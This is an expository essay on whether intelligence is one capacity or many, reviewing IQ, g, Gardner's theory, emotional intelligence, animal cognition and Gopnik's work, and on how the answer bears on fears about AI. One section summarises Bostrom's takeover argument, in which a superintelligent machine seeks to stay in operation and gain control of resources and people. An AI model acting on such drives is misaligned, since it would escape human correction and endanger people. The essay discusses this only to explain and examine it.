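# Pluralist accounts of intelligence and the fear of AI

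## What intelligence means and what people fear about AI

Intelligence pluralism is the view that intelligence consists of several capacities that cannot be reduced to a single measure. Pluralists include the reasoning that IQ tests reward, and some add empathy, social skill or even the ability to survive and reproduce. Intelligence realism is the opposing view that intelligence is one universal capacity, by which one could in principle compare a person, an octopus and a computer program. The disagreement matters to the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) because the best-known warnings concern machines *more intelligent* than people. Some pluralists reply that "more intelligent" has no clear meaning here, and that much of the fear depends on it.

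To judge that reply one has to know what "intelligence" means in the warnings, and what people are afraid of. Neither is simple.

### A test score, a capacity to reach goals, a compliment

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. They include "the capacity to acquire capacity" and the psychologist Edwin Boring's remark that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. Three uses of the word matter for arguments about AI, and people easily switch between them.

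Boring was referring to test scores. The French psychologist Alfred Binet built the first modern intelligence test in 1905 to assess children with learning problems, using thirty short tasks such as counting coins, comparing weights and remembering digits. The intelligence quotient, or IQ, was originally the age at which a child performed divided by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Testers now fit scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, in the United States, a standard deviation of 15. An IQ therefore measures a person only relative to other people. Legg and Hutter (2007) argue in *Universal Intelligence* that this makes it unsuitable for machines, because some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the field of competitors changes as the technology advances.

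People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists call the positive manifold. The general factor, or *g*, is a statistical measure of what the scores have in common. Researchers calculate it from the correlations among many people's results on many tests and cannot observe it directly in any one person. They disagree about whether it is more than a summary of those results. The psychologist Arthur Jensen defined intelligence as a general factor that runs through all types of performance. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes pluralists as treating *g* as a construct that may correspond to no natural kind. The best-known pluralist is the psychologist Howard Gardner, who proposed the theory of multiple intelligences.

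Either way, the correlations were measured in people. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) note that language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests, but deny that this implies human-level general intelligence. Skill at test puzzles perhaps goes along with a wider set of abilities in humans, but it need not in a machine.

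AI researchers often mean something else by the word, namely success at reaching goals. Legg and Hutter boiled their collection down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts in. They also turned the sentence into a formula, which Oldenburg and colleagues write as

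$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} w_\mu V_\mu^\pi$$

where $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of all environments, $V_\mu^\pi$ is how well the agent can expect to do in environment $\mu$, and $w_\mu$ is the weight that environment carries. Multiply each result by its weight, add everything up, and every agent gets a single number.

The weights can determine which agent scores higher. Suppose there were only two environments, a maze and a negotiation. A maze specialist scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the negotiation, and a negotiator scores the reverse. With a weight of 0.8 on the maze and 0.2 on the negotiation, the specialist gets 0.76 and the negotiator 0.34. Swapping the weights swaps the totals. Legg and Hutter put most of the weight on simple environments, which a short computer program can generate. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes a different way of comparing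 agents, lists two problems with this. The total depends on which reference computer one uses to measure program length. The weighting also favours agents that do well in simple environments, because performance in environments with a complexity of 100 or below almost completely determines the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel adopt nearly the same definition (the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information) but reach the opposite conclusion about ranking. They think any single score is arbitrary because there are so many possible goals and environments, and so many equally plausible ways to weight them.

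Intelligence is also a word of praise. Legg and Hutter say the old debates were heated because the stakes include "how we measure and value humans": whether one employee is smarter than another, or men than women, or one race than another. Gardner makes value part of his definition, in which an intelligence is the ability to solve problems or make products that some culture values. People can also withdraw the praise. Chilson and Schwitzgebel recall that mastery of chess once counted as a pinnacle of human intellect but was no longer enough once machines achieved it. So someone told that a machine will be "more intelligent than you" may well feel demoted, even if the engineer who said it meant only something about goals and environments.

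### One capacity or many

Oldenburg and colleagues break realism into three claims: a single process constitutes intelligence in every intelligent system, scientists can discover that process, and they can then rank systems by how closely each approximates it. Pluralists deny all three. They hold that there are many such processes with no common measure, that scientists can understand each only in the setting where it developed, and that comparing the "intelligence" of very different systems is therefore impossible or meaningless.

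Researchers can take positions between these extremes. Someone may believe that a single process underlies intelligence but still test machines one domain at a time, because no universal test is workable yet. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the single scale but grant that a chess program is narrower than a person on almost any plausible measure. This mild pluralism allows many more comparisons than the strict version, which allows hardly any.

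### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "superintelligence", which many of the warnings use. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, defines it as any intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". His earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998), names scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields in which such an intellect would be much smarter than the best human brains. He leaves open whether it would be conscious, and whether it would be a computer, a network of computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue. He excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects and in many fields they do much worse than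 one brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

The classic argument for expecting something of this kind came from I. J. Good, a statistician and colleague of the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. From there his argument takes three steps:

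1. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better than any person at designing machines, and could design machines better still.
3. Those machines could do the same in their turn, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explains why the machine could improve on itself. If people designed it, and it can design something better than the best that people can design, then it can design something better than itself. He assumes that nothing prevents this, such as a disaster, a lack of motivation or a deliberate decision to stop it. In his account, the sequence of better and better machines leads to a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

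Chalmers acknowledges that the argument assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. Otherwise, he writes, the notion of a machine above the human level does not make sense. He grants that someone might question both assumptions, but he adopts them for now and promises to consider how the argument might go without them.

Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he did not simply fear the prospect. He called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers leaves out this condition when he quotes the passage, and so do Chilson and Schwitzgebel.

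### Four different worries

That condition points to one fear about AI. There are at least three others, and people who report "concern" in a survey may have any of them.

Good's condition touches on the fear that people will lose control of very capable systems. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* outlines the argument in Bostrom's book that human extinction is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion. The argument rests on several premises, none of which requires the machine to hate anyone. A machine on its way to superintelligence would have the means to bring any resources on earth, including people, under its control. Its abilities would not determine its final goals, because almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. And agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying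 in operation and gaining resources, a claim known as instrumental convergence.

Misuse is a separate matter, because a system that does exactly what its owner wants is still dangerous if the owner wants something terrible. Good (1962) had already considered who should own such a machine. He thought that sooner or later there should be only one, under United Nations control, since otherwise the machines might come into conflict. Chalmers lists an arms race of warring machines and the power to destroy the planet among the possible dangers. Misinformation is a more ordinary case that doesn't require superintelligence, and Oldenburg and colleagues mention it among the present-day concerns of pluralists.

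People also fear losing their work and their social standing to AI. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) expected people to hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, after which no one would need to work. He allowed that this might lead to a Utopia. For someone who lives on a wage, the same prospect threatens their income, and also their standing, because jobs and hard-won skills confer rank.

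Finally, people may fear losing whatever makes humans special. Turing described this fear in his 1951 talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* and thought that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at the right moment, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He compared this with the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede us, which troubles nobody because it seems millions of years away. He said it was customary to offer comfort by naming a human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate. Turing declined to do so because he did not believe that anyone could set such bounds.

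His example of the power switch separates this worry from the fear of losing control, because the humiliation remains even when the switch works. The worry also differs from the loss of standing, since a person could keep the same job, salary and reputation among the neighbours and still mind that the human species no longer comes first.

### The claim, and four routes to less fear

The claim under test is that fear of AI rests on a wrong idea of intelligence. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has defended a version of it in an essay. The claim goes well beyond pluralism. Oldenburg and colleagues describe pluralists as having their own worries about biased algorithms in criminal justice, displaced workers and misinformation, each of which calls for its own remedy. An argument that pluralism should reduce fear has to show that a particular worry depends on the idea of intelligence that pluralists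 reject. A new definition of intelligence might reduce fear in four ways.

1. It denies that anyone can rank minds. Without a common scale, "more intelligent than humans" has no definite meaning, and Good's sequence of ever more intelligent machines has no ladder to climb. The worry about losing control is the main target.
2. It names abilities that machines lack. If empathy and social skill are part of intelligence, a machine without them is not superintelligent, however well it does at mathematics, and people keep both the work that calls for those abilities and a reason to think themselves distinctive.
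3. It separates intelligence from the drive to survive and dominate. Living things have that drive because of how they evolved, on this view, and a machine could be very good at solving problems without any wish to outlast people or to rule them. Here too the target is loss of control.
4. It loosens the tie between intelligence and social rank. If people stopped treating cognitive ability as the measure of a person's worth, a machine that outdid them at it would cost them less, both in their standing with one another and in their view of the species.

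## The case for several intelligences in people

Psychologists place people on a single scale of intelligence, and the correlations between mental tests give them good grounds for it. This is a difficulty for anyone who denies that minds can be placed on a single scale. Pluralists have given two different answers. Howard Gardner and others looked for abilities that ordinary tests miss and argued that each varies more or less independently. Other researchers accept the correlations but deny that a single capacity has to produce them. This second answer is less famous than Gardner's but has held up much better.

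### How to extract g

Suppose a psychologist gives four tests to a large group of people and calculates the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 0 means that scores on one test don't help predict scores on the other, and 1 means that they predict them perfectly. The figures in this table are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Pattern puzzles | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Mental rotation |
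|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern puzzles | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Arithmetic | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Mental rotation | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Every figure is positive, which is the positive manifold. The psychologist now supposes that each score reflects one factor common to all the tests, plus something peculiar to that test. A test's loading, written $\lambda$, is its correlation with the common factor. If only the factor connects two tests, their correlation is the product of their loadings, and three correlations are enough to work back to a loading. For pattern puzzles (1), with vocabulary (2) and arithmetic (3):

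$$\lambda_1^2 = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{13}}{r_{23}} = \frac{0.56 \times 0.48}{0.42} = 0.64$$

So pattern puzzles have a loading of 0.8, and the same calculation gives 0.7 for vocabulary, 0.6 for arithmetic and 0.5 for mental rotation. The square of a loading is the share of the differences in scores on that test that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 64, 49, 36 and 25 percent, which average 43.5 percent. Real results never fit this neatly, so a computer searches for the loadings that fit best. For large and varied sets of tests, psychologists usually quote an average share of about 40 to 50 percent, which leaves at least half of the differences to something other than *g*.

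*The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026) recounts that the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, *g*, at the start of the twentieth century because children's abilities in seemingly unrelated subjects correlated. Later researchers found that one factor was not enough. Two vocabulary tests, for example, correlate more strongly than *g* alone would explain. For a 1993 book, John Carroll reanalysed several hundred sets of test data and arranged the results in three layers, with narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and *g* at the top. The broad abilities include visual processing, fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised intelligence (using what one has learned). Most psychologists who study test scores now work with some version of this scheme, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, so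 they already accept that people have several abilities. They disagree with Gardner about whether anything general connects them.

Jensen (1986) argues that the general factor, *g*, comes out much the same from quite different sets of tests, provided that the tests are numerous and varied. Some of this agreement is mathematically guaranteed. Johnson et al. (2004) cite a 1938 theorem that if many scores all correlate positively, any two totals of them with positive weights will correlate almost perfectly. Extracting similar factors from the same tests by several methods is therefore weak evidence that *g* is stable. Comparing separate test batteries is a harder check, and Johnson and Bouchard (2005) report that the general factors from three batteries correlated completely. This is good evidence that *g* is stable, but it doesn't show what produces *g*.

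### Gardner's eight intelligences

Kaufman, Kaufman and Plucker (2012), in *Contemporary Theories of Intelligence*, describe Gardner's theory as partly a response to what traditional tests leave out. Gardner had been a serious pianist, and as a student he noticed that developmental psychologists hardly mentioned the arts. In 1979 a Dutch foundation funded a Harvard project on human potential, and Gardner's part was to write a book about what biologists and behavioural scientists had learned about cognition. He studied brain damage in the mornings and children in the afternoons. The book, *Frames of Mind*, appeared in 1983.

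Howard Gardner's *Frames of Mind* listed seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic (skill in using the body), interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). In the mid-1990s he added an eighth, the naturalist intelligence, which is the ability to tell apart plants, animals, clouds and other things in nature. He thinks city dwellers use it to tell apart kinds of cars and sweaters. He has also partly accepted an "existential" intelligence for thinking about big questions.

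Besides asking whether some culture values a skill, Gardner looks for eight signs:

1. Brain damage can destroy it, or spare it, in isolation.
2. Prodigies and savants (people with one outstanding skill and low ability elsewhere) have it to an extreme degree.
3. It has an identifiable core operation, such as telling pitches apart.
4. People develop it along its own path from novice to expert.
5. It has a plausible evolutionary history.
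6. Laboratory experiments support its separateness.
7. Test scores support its separateness.
8. People can express it in a system of symbols, such as musical notation.

Gardner's strongest evidence came from people with brain damage. Some patients can no longer read words but can still read numbers, name objects and write normally. *The Dissociation between Linguistic Intelligence and Logical-Mathematical Intelligence* (Gardner, 2026) adds newer cases from the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko's laboratory. Her team tested two patients with aphasia so severe that they could neither produce nor understand ordinary language. They could still find the missing piece in a grid of geometric patterns, or work out the rule that turned one row of digits into another. In healthy volunteers, logical reasoning did not engage the brain's language system. Prodigies also support the case for separate intelligences,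 because a child who plays the piano exceptionally well may be ordinary at everything else.

These cases show that a person can lose one ability and keep another, but not that the abilities are uncorrelated across people. Similarly, someone can lose the use of one leg and keep the other, yet people with a strong left leg usually have a strong right leg too. James Flynn, known for documenting the rise of IQ scores over the twentieth century, argues in *Towards a theory of intelligence beyond g* (2006) that solving problems on the spot and reasoning about arithmetic belong to the same group of correlated abilities, but that brain physiology and the pattern of IQ gains over time show they function independently. Some of Gardner's other signs are even less useful for deciding between the theories. RIOT IQ, which sells IQ tests and so has an interest in the answer, makes the fair point in *Are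 there multiple intelligences in the human mind* that his account of how children acquire language is excellent but would fit many theories.

### Social, practical and emotional intelligence

Before Gardner, the psychologist Edward Thorndike had distinguished abstract, mechanical and social intelligence in 1920. He described social intelligence as the ability to understand and manage people and to act wisely in human relations. His example was the best mechanic in a factory, who may still fail as a foreman.

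Robert Sternberg proposed three intelligences in 1985. Analytical intelligence helps people do well on school tests, creative intelligence helps them with new situations, and practical intelligence helps them with everyday tasks that have no single right answer. Macmillan's *Theories of Multiple Intelligences*, a textbook chapter, describes the tests that he and his collaborators developed with support from the College Board, which runs the SAT, a US university entrance test. One creative task is to caption an untitled cartoon. Sternberg's team reported that adding such measures improved predictions of students' first-year grades. That is a good reason for a university to use them, but it doesn't establish three separate intelligences, because a new test can improve a prediction and still correlate with the old ones.

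Peter Salovey and John Mayer introduced emotional intelligence as a scientific concept in 1990. They defined it as the ability to monitor one's own and other people's feelings, to tell them apart, and to use that information in thinking and acting. Many questionnaires with "emotional intelligence" in their titles have people rate their own ability. Salovey, Mayer and David Caruso instead developed a test in which people perform tasks, such as naming the emotion in a photographed face or judging how well a response would calm someone down.

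Gardner (1999), in *Who Owns Intelligence?*, doubts tests of emotional intelligence because people can't agree on what emotionally intelligent behaviour is, and because the scores may mostly reflect skill with language and logic. He would rather watch how someone handles a fight between two teenagers.

### What the tests found

Psychologists can test whether these abilities are separate by measuring them in the same people. In *Beyond g*, Visser tested all eight of Gardner's intelligences this way, and she also published the study with Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon in 2006. She gave 200 people two tests for each intelligence and a separate test of general cognitive ability. Every purely cognitive test correlated with general ability, and the results contained a large general factor. The two tests most strongly related to this factor were a mathematical reasoning test and a classification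 task meant to measure naturalist intelligence, which Gardner had added to his list as a separate intelligence.

The exceptions were the musical tests, the bodily-kinesthetic tests and one of the intrapersonal tests, which did not correlate with general ability. Gardner could claim these as successes, but critics can reply that most people would hesitate to call these abilities intelligence. The musical result may also depend on the test. *Are Mathematical and Musical Abilities Related Beyond Intelligence?* (2026) used three music tests, only two of which correlated with intelligence scores. The researchers suggest that the uncorrelated test relies more on perception, and that the one with the most consistent correlations relies more on working memory, the ability to keep things in mind while using them.

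Gardner objected that Visser's tests relied so much on language and logic that the scores were bound to correlate. The objection has some merit, since a written test of social skill also tests reading. But Visser had included nonverbal measures for most of the intelligences. Waterhouse (2023), in *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth*, adds that no standard tests exist for the eight intelligences and that Gardner left it to others to develop them. Without such tests, neither side can settle the dispute.

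Waterhouse's review, the most recent thorough one, covers a handful of similar studies. One found separate linguistic, logical-mathematical and spatial scales. Another gave 294 children both a conventional ability battery and tasks built to assess Gardner's intelligences. The researchers found one factor for each set of tasks but none common to both. Waterhouse counts this against Gardner, because his intelligences again correlated with one another. It also counts a little in his favour, since his tasks apparently captured something that the conventional battery missed. In another study, the best model treated the intelligences as correlated but partly distinct, though even that model did not fit the data fully.

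Brain research has not established the stronger claim. Shearer (2018), in *Multiple Intelligences in Teaching and Education*, matched more than 500 studies of brain function to the eight intelligences and found activity patterns that fitted each of them. But sorting existing results under eight headings can't show whether eight is the right number. Waterhouse points out that nobody has tested the proposed brain basis directly, and that each of the networks neuroscientists have found serves many kinds of thinking. She is also unconvinced by good results in classrooms. In one study, 46 nursing students taught with Gardner's ideas outscored 44 taught in the usual way. Repetition, novelty or an enthusiastic teacher could explain such a result, and most of these studies lack suitable control groups.

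Emotional intelligence has done better, but as an ability closely related to *g*. In *Emotional Intelligence Is a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014) gave 688 college students fifteen tests of five conventional abilities and six tests of perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. Two models fitted adequately. One has eight correlated factors with no higher factor above them. In the other, emotional intelligence is a broad ability on Carroll's middle layer, alongside visual processing, and has a loading of 0.80 on *g*, so it shares about 64 percent of its variance with *g*.

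*A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren, 2019) supported the layered model with different measures and 830 people. *How multidimensional is emotional intelligence* found that emotional abilities predicted outcomes such as students' grades beyond what general ability predicted, although only emotion regulation was distinct and reliable enough to score separately. So emotional intelligence seems to be a real mental ability, partly because it behaves like the others and correlates with them.

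Gardner has been inconsistent about what these results mean for his theory. He and a colleague once wrote that significant correlations on suitable tests would invalidate the supposed independence of the intelligences. In *Multiple Intelligences in 2026*, Gardner (2026) says that no experiment, or "sheaf of experiments", can prove the theory right or wrong, because it is a synthesis of hundreds of studies. He compares his work to geology and evolutionary biology. He also claims that strength in language does not predict strength in logic or spatial thinking, which a century of test data contradicts. Yet he says in the same interview that he might merge two intelligences if he were convinced they were highly correlated, and that he has no objection to a central mechanism that integrates them. This milder position is much easier to defend and quite close to Carroll's.

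### A common factor without a common cause

The second pluralist reply is that several different mechanisms can produce the same correlations between test scores. Factor analysis only summarises those correlations, so it cannot show that they have a single cause.

The oldest alternative is the sampling theory of Thorndike and Godfrey Thomson. It holds that the mind contains many small, unrelated processes and that each test draws on some of them. If two tests each use six equally important processes and share three of them, their scores will correlate at 0.5 because of the overlap, without any general ability.

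Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway revised this idea in 2016 as process overlap theory. They distinguish specialised processes, such as those for spatial or verbal material, from executive ones, such as directing attention and keeping information in mind. Nearly every demanding test needs the executive processes, so they overlap across tests far more than the specialised ones do. They can also be a bottleneck, since someone with excellent spatial skills still fails a spatial puzzle if they lose track of its rules. Kovacs and Conway see *g* as a result of this overlap and bottleneck, not their cause, much as a share index summarises prices without setting them.

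Han van der Maas and colleagues put forward a different explanation, mutualism, in 2006. They borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where species can help one another to flourish. A child with a larger vocabulary gets more out of an arithmetic lesson, and a child who reasons well works out more new words from their context. In the model, each ability grows according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\,\frac{x_i x_j}{K_i}$$

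where $x_i$ is the level of ability $i$, $a_i$ is its growth rate, $K_i$ is the level it would reach alone, and $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps it. The first part describes growth that slows as the ability nears its limit. The second part adds the help from the other abilities. Growth stops when

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

If a child has only two abilities, with separate limits of 10 and 6, and each helps the other with a strength of 0.2, the child ends up at about 11.7 and 8.3, so the weaker ability gains more. Across thousands of such children, if the two limits are unrelated and vary equally, the final abilities will still correlate at $2 \times 0.2/(1 + 0.2^2)$, or about 0.38. With more abilities, all helping one another, the result is a positive manifold, and a psychologist who analysed the scores would extract *g* even though nothing inside any of these children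 corresponds to it.

Correlations alone can't show which of these mechanisms is at work, or whether a general capacity is at work instead. Researchers need other evidence, such as whether children who gain in vocabulary go on to gain in reasoning, as mutualism implies. A realist may also think that process overlap theory is close to their own view, because if a few executive processes limit performance on almost every hard task, one could call those processes general intelligence. Kovacs and Conway would answer that these are several processes, and that a person can be good at one and poor at another.

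None of this stops anyone from ranking people by *g*, and the ranking remains useful for predicting how they will do on other tests. What pluralists gain is a reason not to treat it as the measure of a single substance that a mind could have more and more of. Mutualism also explains why a machine's abilities need not go together as people's do, since on this account the correlations come from the way human abilities develop. (Whether they do is a question for measurements on machines.)

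### Why "intelligences" and not "talents"

Gardner openly credits his choice of word for much of the attention his theory received. In *Multiple Intelligences After Twenty Years*, Gardner (2003) recalls deciding at some point to write of multiple intelligences "rather than abilities or gifts". He is confident that a book called "Seven Talents" would not have received the same attention. In 2026 he said more bluntly that even critical people would have agreed with a theory of multiple talents and let the topic drop.

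Much of the theory still holds if the "intelligences" are called "talents" instead. Patients who have lost their language can still solve pattern puzzles. Some people have a remarkable talent for music and no particular talent for algebra, and Visser's correlations are unchanged. Psychologists would still have to find out how far the talents vary together and why, and the evidence is strongest on those questions.

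This removes the quarrel with the psychologists who, in Gardner's view, believe that only they may define intelligence. It also removes a claim about status. Gardner had been disappointed that "cognitively developed" seemed to mean "thinking like a scientist", and he wanted artists to count as equally developed. To call music an intelligence is to insist that it deserves as much respect as mathematics. One can agree wholeheartedly with that, but no correlation could prove or refute it.

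Gardner's list of intelligences also depends partly on values. Brain damage can destroy the ability to recognise faces while leaving the rest of the mind largely intact, which is the sort of evidence he looks for. He still excluded face recognition, because cultures don't seem to value it highly. He concedes that what counts as an intelligence is in the end "a judgment call".

However, he limits what counts as intelligence. He compares the concept to an elastic band that can stretch until it snaps, and he refuses to stretch it to cover creativity, personality or morality. He points out that eight of the fourteen men who planned the Final Solution held doctorates from major European universities. He also separates morality from the personal intelligences, which seem the most likely to make a clever being kind. He warns that someone highly sensitive to other people's emotions may still use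 that sensitivity to manipulate or deceive them.

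## The case from other species and from human development

Gardner and his critics argue about how people differ from one another. Defenders of a stronger form of pluralism start with animals such as ants and octopuses, whose minds differ far more than any two people's do, and conclude that some kinds of intelligence cannot be compared at all. The psychologist Alison Gopnik reaches a related conclusion from human life alone, because she thinks a small child, a working adult and a grandmother are intelligent in different ways.

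### Intelligence and its setting

Oldenburg and colleagues are strict pluralists who deny all three realist claims: that intelligence is one process, that scientists can discover it, and that they can rank different systems by it. Realists and pluralists disagree about the role of an animal's surroundings. Realists can agree that one has to watch an ant in the desert to find out what it can do. But for pluralists the desert is part of the ant's intelligence, so someone who leaves it out in order to compare the ant with a person has nothing left to compare.

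A realist can allow that different systems are best under different limits on time, memory or energy. A realist can also accept that brains and computers follow different procedures, as long as both approximate the same goal, such as getting the best results from limited computing power. So it isn't enough for a pluralist to point out that animals solve their problems in many different ways.

### How a desert ant gets home

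A desert ant finds its way back to the nest by tracking how far it has travelled and in which directions, a method biologists call path integration. If it walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, it is 50 metres from the nest, and the straight way home is about 37 degrees west of due south. The ant doesn't have to recognise anything along the way, which is useful in a desert without landmarks. The method would do badly in a forest, because obstacles block the straight line and an animal that remembers landmarks has plenty to use.

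Oldenburg and colleagues think this leaves realists with a dilemma. Either there is no best way to navigate, or the best way depends on the setting and so isn't universal. But a realist can easily accept the second option. Legg and Hutter's measure adds up an agent's success over many environments, so an ant that excels in the desert and gets lost in the forest earns credit only for the desert.

The realist reply that Oldenburg and colleagues consider goes further. Ants and people do navigate differently, but both are finding approximate solutions to one abstract problem, which is how to plan a path under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is a description that human observers impose. The ant has no such problem. It does what happened to keep its ancestors alive, and because the ant and the person are different agents in different environments, they are solving different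 problems. (Oldenburg and colleagues have the ants "following chemical gradients" at this point, which doesn't fit the system of distances and directions that they have just described.)

The ant is an awkward example for this answer because it finds its way home by the same calculation that sailors out of sight of land used to make, working out their position from their speed, heading and time travelled. A ship's navigator and an ant have different bodies, histories and purposes, but the same geometry determines the way home for both, and either can get it wrong. Oldenburg and colleagues grant that one can describe ant navigation mathematically, and deny only that all such descriptions fit into a single framework. That position is reasonable, but it is weaker than the claim that two such different creatures can never face the same problem.

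### The octopus and its arms

The octopus poses a different problem, because it is unclear which part of the animal is intelligent. Hoffmann (2023) writes in *Fighting human hubris* that the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived about 600 million years ago and probably resembled a small flattened worm. Large nervous systems therefore evolved separately in the two lines. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, which have their own touch and chemical sensors and can move without instructions from the brain.

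Oldenburg and colleagues argue that the realist must either deny that the processing in an octopus's arms is intelligence or accept that intelligence does not come down to a central algorithm, which they think undermines the idea of a universal one. The realist can reply that we should compare processes, not tissue, and that a single computation can be spread over a body. Pluralists object that this reply assumes what it ought to prove, that intelligence exists apart from a particular body in a particular place. They say one could no more extract "the intelligence algorithm" from an octopus than "the wetness algorithm" from water.

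Hoffmann describes an experiment in which scientists built a transparent maze where an octopus had to send an arm out of the water to reach a treat. The arm's chemical sensors no longer guided it there, so the octopus had to steer it by sight. Most of the animals succeeded. The brain can evidently take control of an arm when it needs to, so the octopus is not simply a collection of eight independent arms. Large computer programs also routinely run on thousands of machines at once, and each is still one program. The octopus shows that intelligence need not be located in one place, but realists can accept that.

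Hoffmann's other examples support pluralism more strongly. In the laboratory, octopuses learn to solve simple mazes and open jars, but rather slowly. Yet some captive octopuses discovered within minutes that they could put out the bright lights over their tanks by squirting water at them. Perhaps the experimenters had set tasks that octopuses don't care about. This is a good reason to distrust a low score on a test designed for another animal. It doesn't make comparisons between species meaningless, though, and Hoffmann makes one himself when he calls octopuses slow learners.

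The general argument against comparing species is that an animal can be judged fairly only in its own environment, with its own body and needs, and that this compares the animal only with itself. If this argument worked, it would also rule out comparing a fisherman with an accountant. Clark's nutcracker, a bird of the crow family, remembers thousands of places where it has stored seeds. A person could hide seeds too, and someone could count how many seeds each found. The count would show which did better at this task, though not which is more intelligent overall.

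### Gopnik on childhood, adulthood and old age

Gopnik's pluralism rests on a less sweeping argument. According to UCTV's *Three Ages, Three Ways of Thinking*, her November 2025 Berkeley lecture, "Three ages and three intelligences: Exploit, Explore, Empower", argued that there is no single all-purpose intelligence, only different kinds of thinking that trade off against one another. Exploitation means setting a goal, making a plan and carrying it out, while exploration means trying things to learn how the world works. The announcement, UC Berkeley Graduate Division's *UC Berkeley Distinguished Faculty Lecture with Alison Gopnik*, links exploration to childhood, the pursuit of goals to adulthood, and care and teaching to old age. The abstract of an earlier talk, Santa Fe Institute's *Transmission versus truth*, contains a blunter claim, that general intelligence does not exist, "artificial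 or natural".

The trade-off between exploring and exploiting comes from computer science. Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, explains it with a choice between a reliable restaurant and a new one. Some invented numbers show why the choice is hard. The old restaurant always gives you a meal worth 7 points. The new one is equally likely to be a 9 or a 4, an average of 6.5. On your last night in town, the old one is the better choice. If you have ten nights left, going to the old one every night gives you 70 points. If you try the new one first and it is good, you keep going and get 90. If it is bad, you go back to the old one and get 67. The average is 78.5, so exploring is better over ten nights, even though the first meal is worth less on average and may be much worse.

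This is one reason to explore early, while there is still time to use what you learn. Another has to do with getting stuck. Someone who only ever makes small changes, and keeps those that help, will end up at the best solution nearby and never find a much better one further off. A method called simulated annealing avoids this by sometimes accepting a change for the worse. In the usual version, it accepts a step that makes things worse by an amount $\Delta$ with probability

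$$p = e^{-\Delta/T}$$

where $T$ is called the temperature. For a step that costs 1 point, the probability is about 61 percent at a temperature of 2 and less than 1 percent at a temperature of 0.2. The search starts hot, jumping all over the place, and then cools until it accepts almost nothing but improvements.

Gopnik thinks human childhood works in the same way. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, she describes her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He banged it and turned it over, but ate very little of it. He could do this because somebody else was feeding him. Children in foraging societies don't produce as much food as they eat until they are at least 15, whereas chimpanzees do so at about 7. Gopnik also says that species with longer childhoods generally, though not always, have larger brains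 and rely more on learning. Crows are fledglings for a long time, while chickens mature quickly and learn little. In Mindscape's *Alison Gopnik on Children, AI, and Modes of Thinking*, she concedes that the octopus is an exception, since it is clever but doesn't have a long childhood.

### What the experiments with children found

The best evidence for this part of Gopnik's account comes from tasks on which children beat adults. In one, her team showed children and adults a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks are on it. Both groups first expected individual blocks to work. When the evidence showed that only combinations worked, young children were much better than adults at applying this to new blocks. The team found the same pattern with low-income families in Peru.

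In another experiment, some blocks earned a reward and others, those that were both black and striped, brought a penalty. After one bad result with such a block, adults tended to assume something broader, such as that all black blocks were bad. They stopped trying those blocks and never found out they were wrong. Preschoolers kept trying everything and learned the rule.

Gopnik acknowledges that adults almost always do better on laboratory tasks, and she presents these results as informative exceptions. The experiments therefore support only the claim that young children sometimes consider possibilities that adults dismiss too early, which is narrower than the claim in her lecture title.

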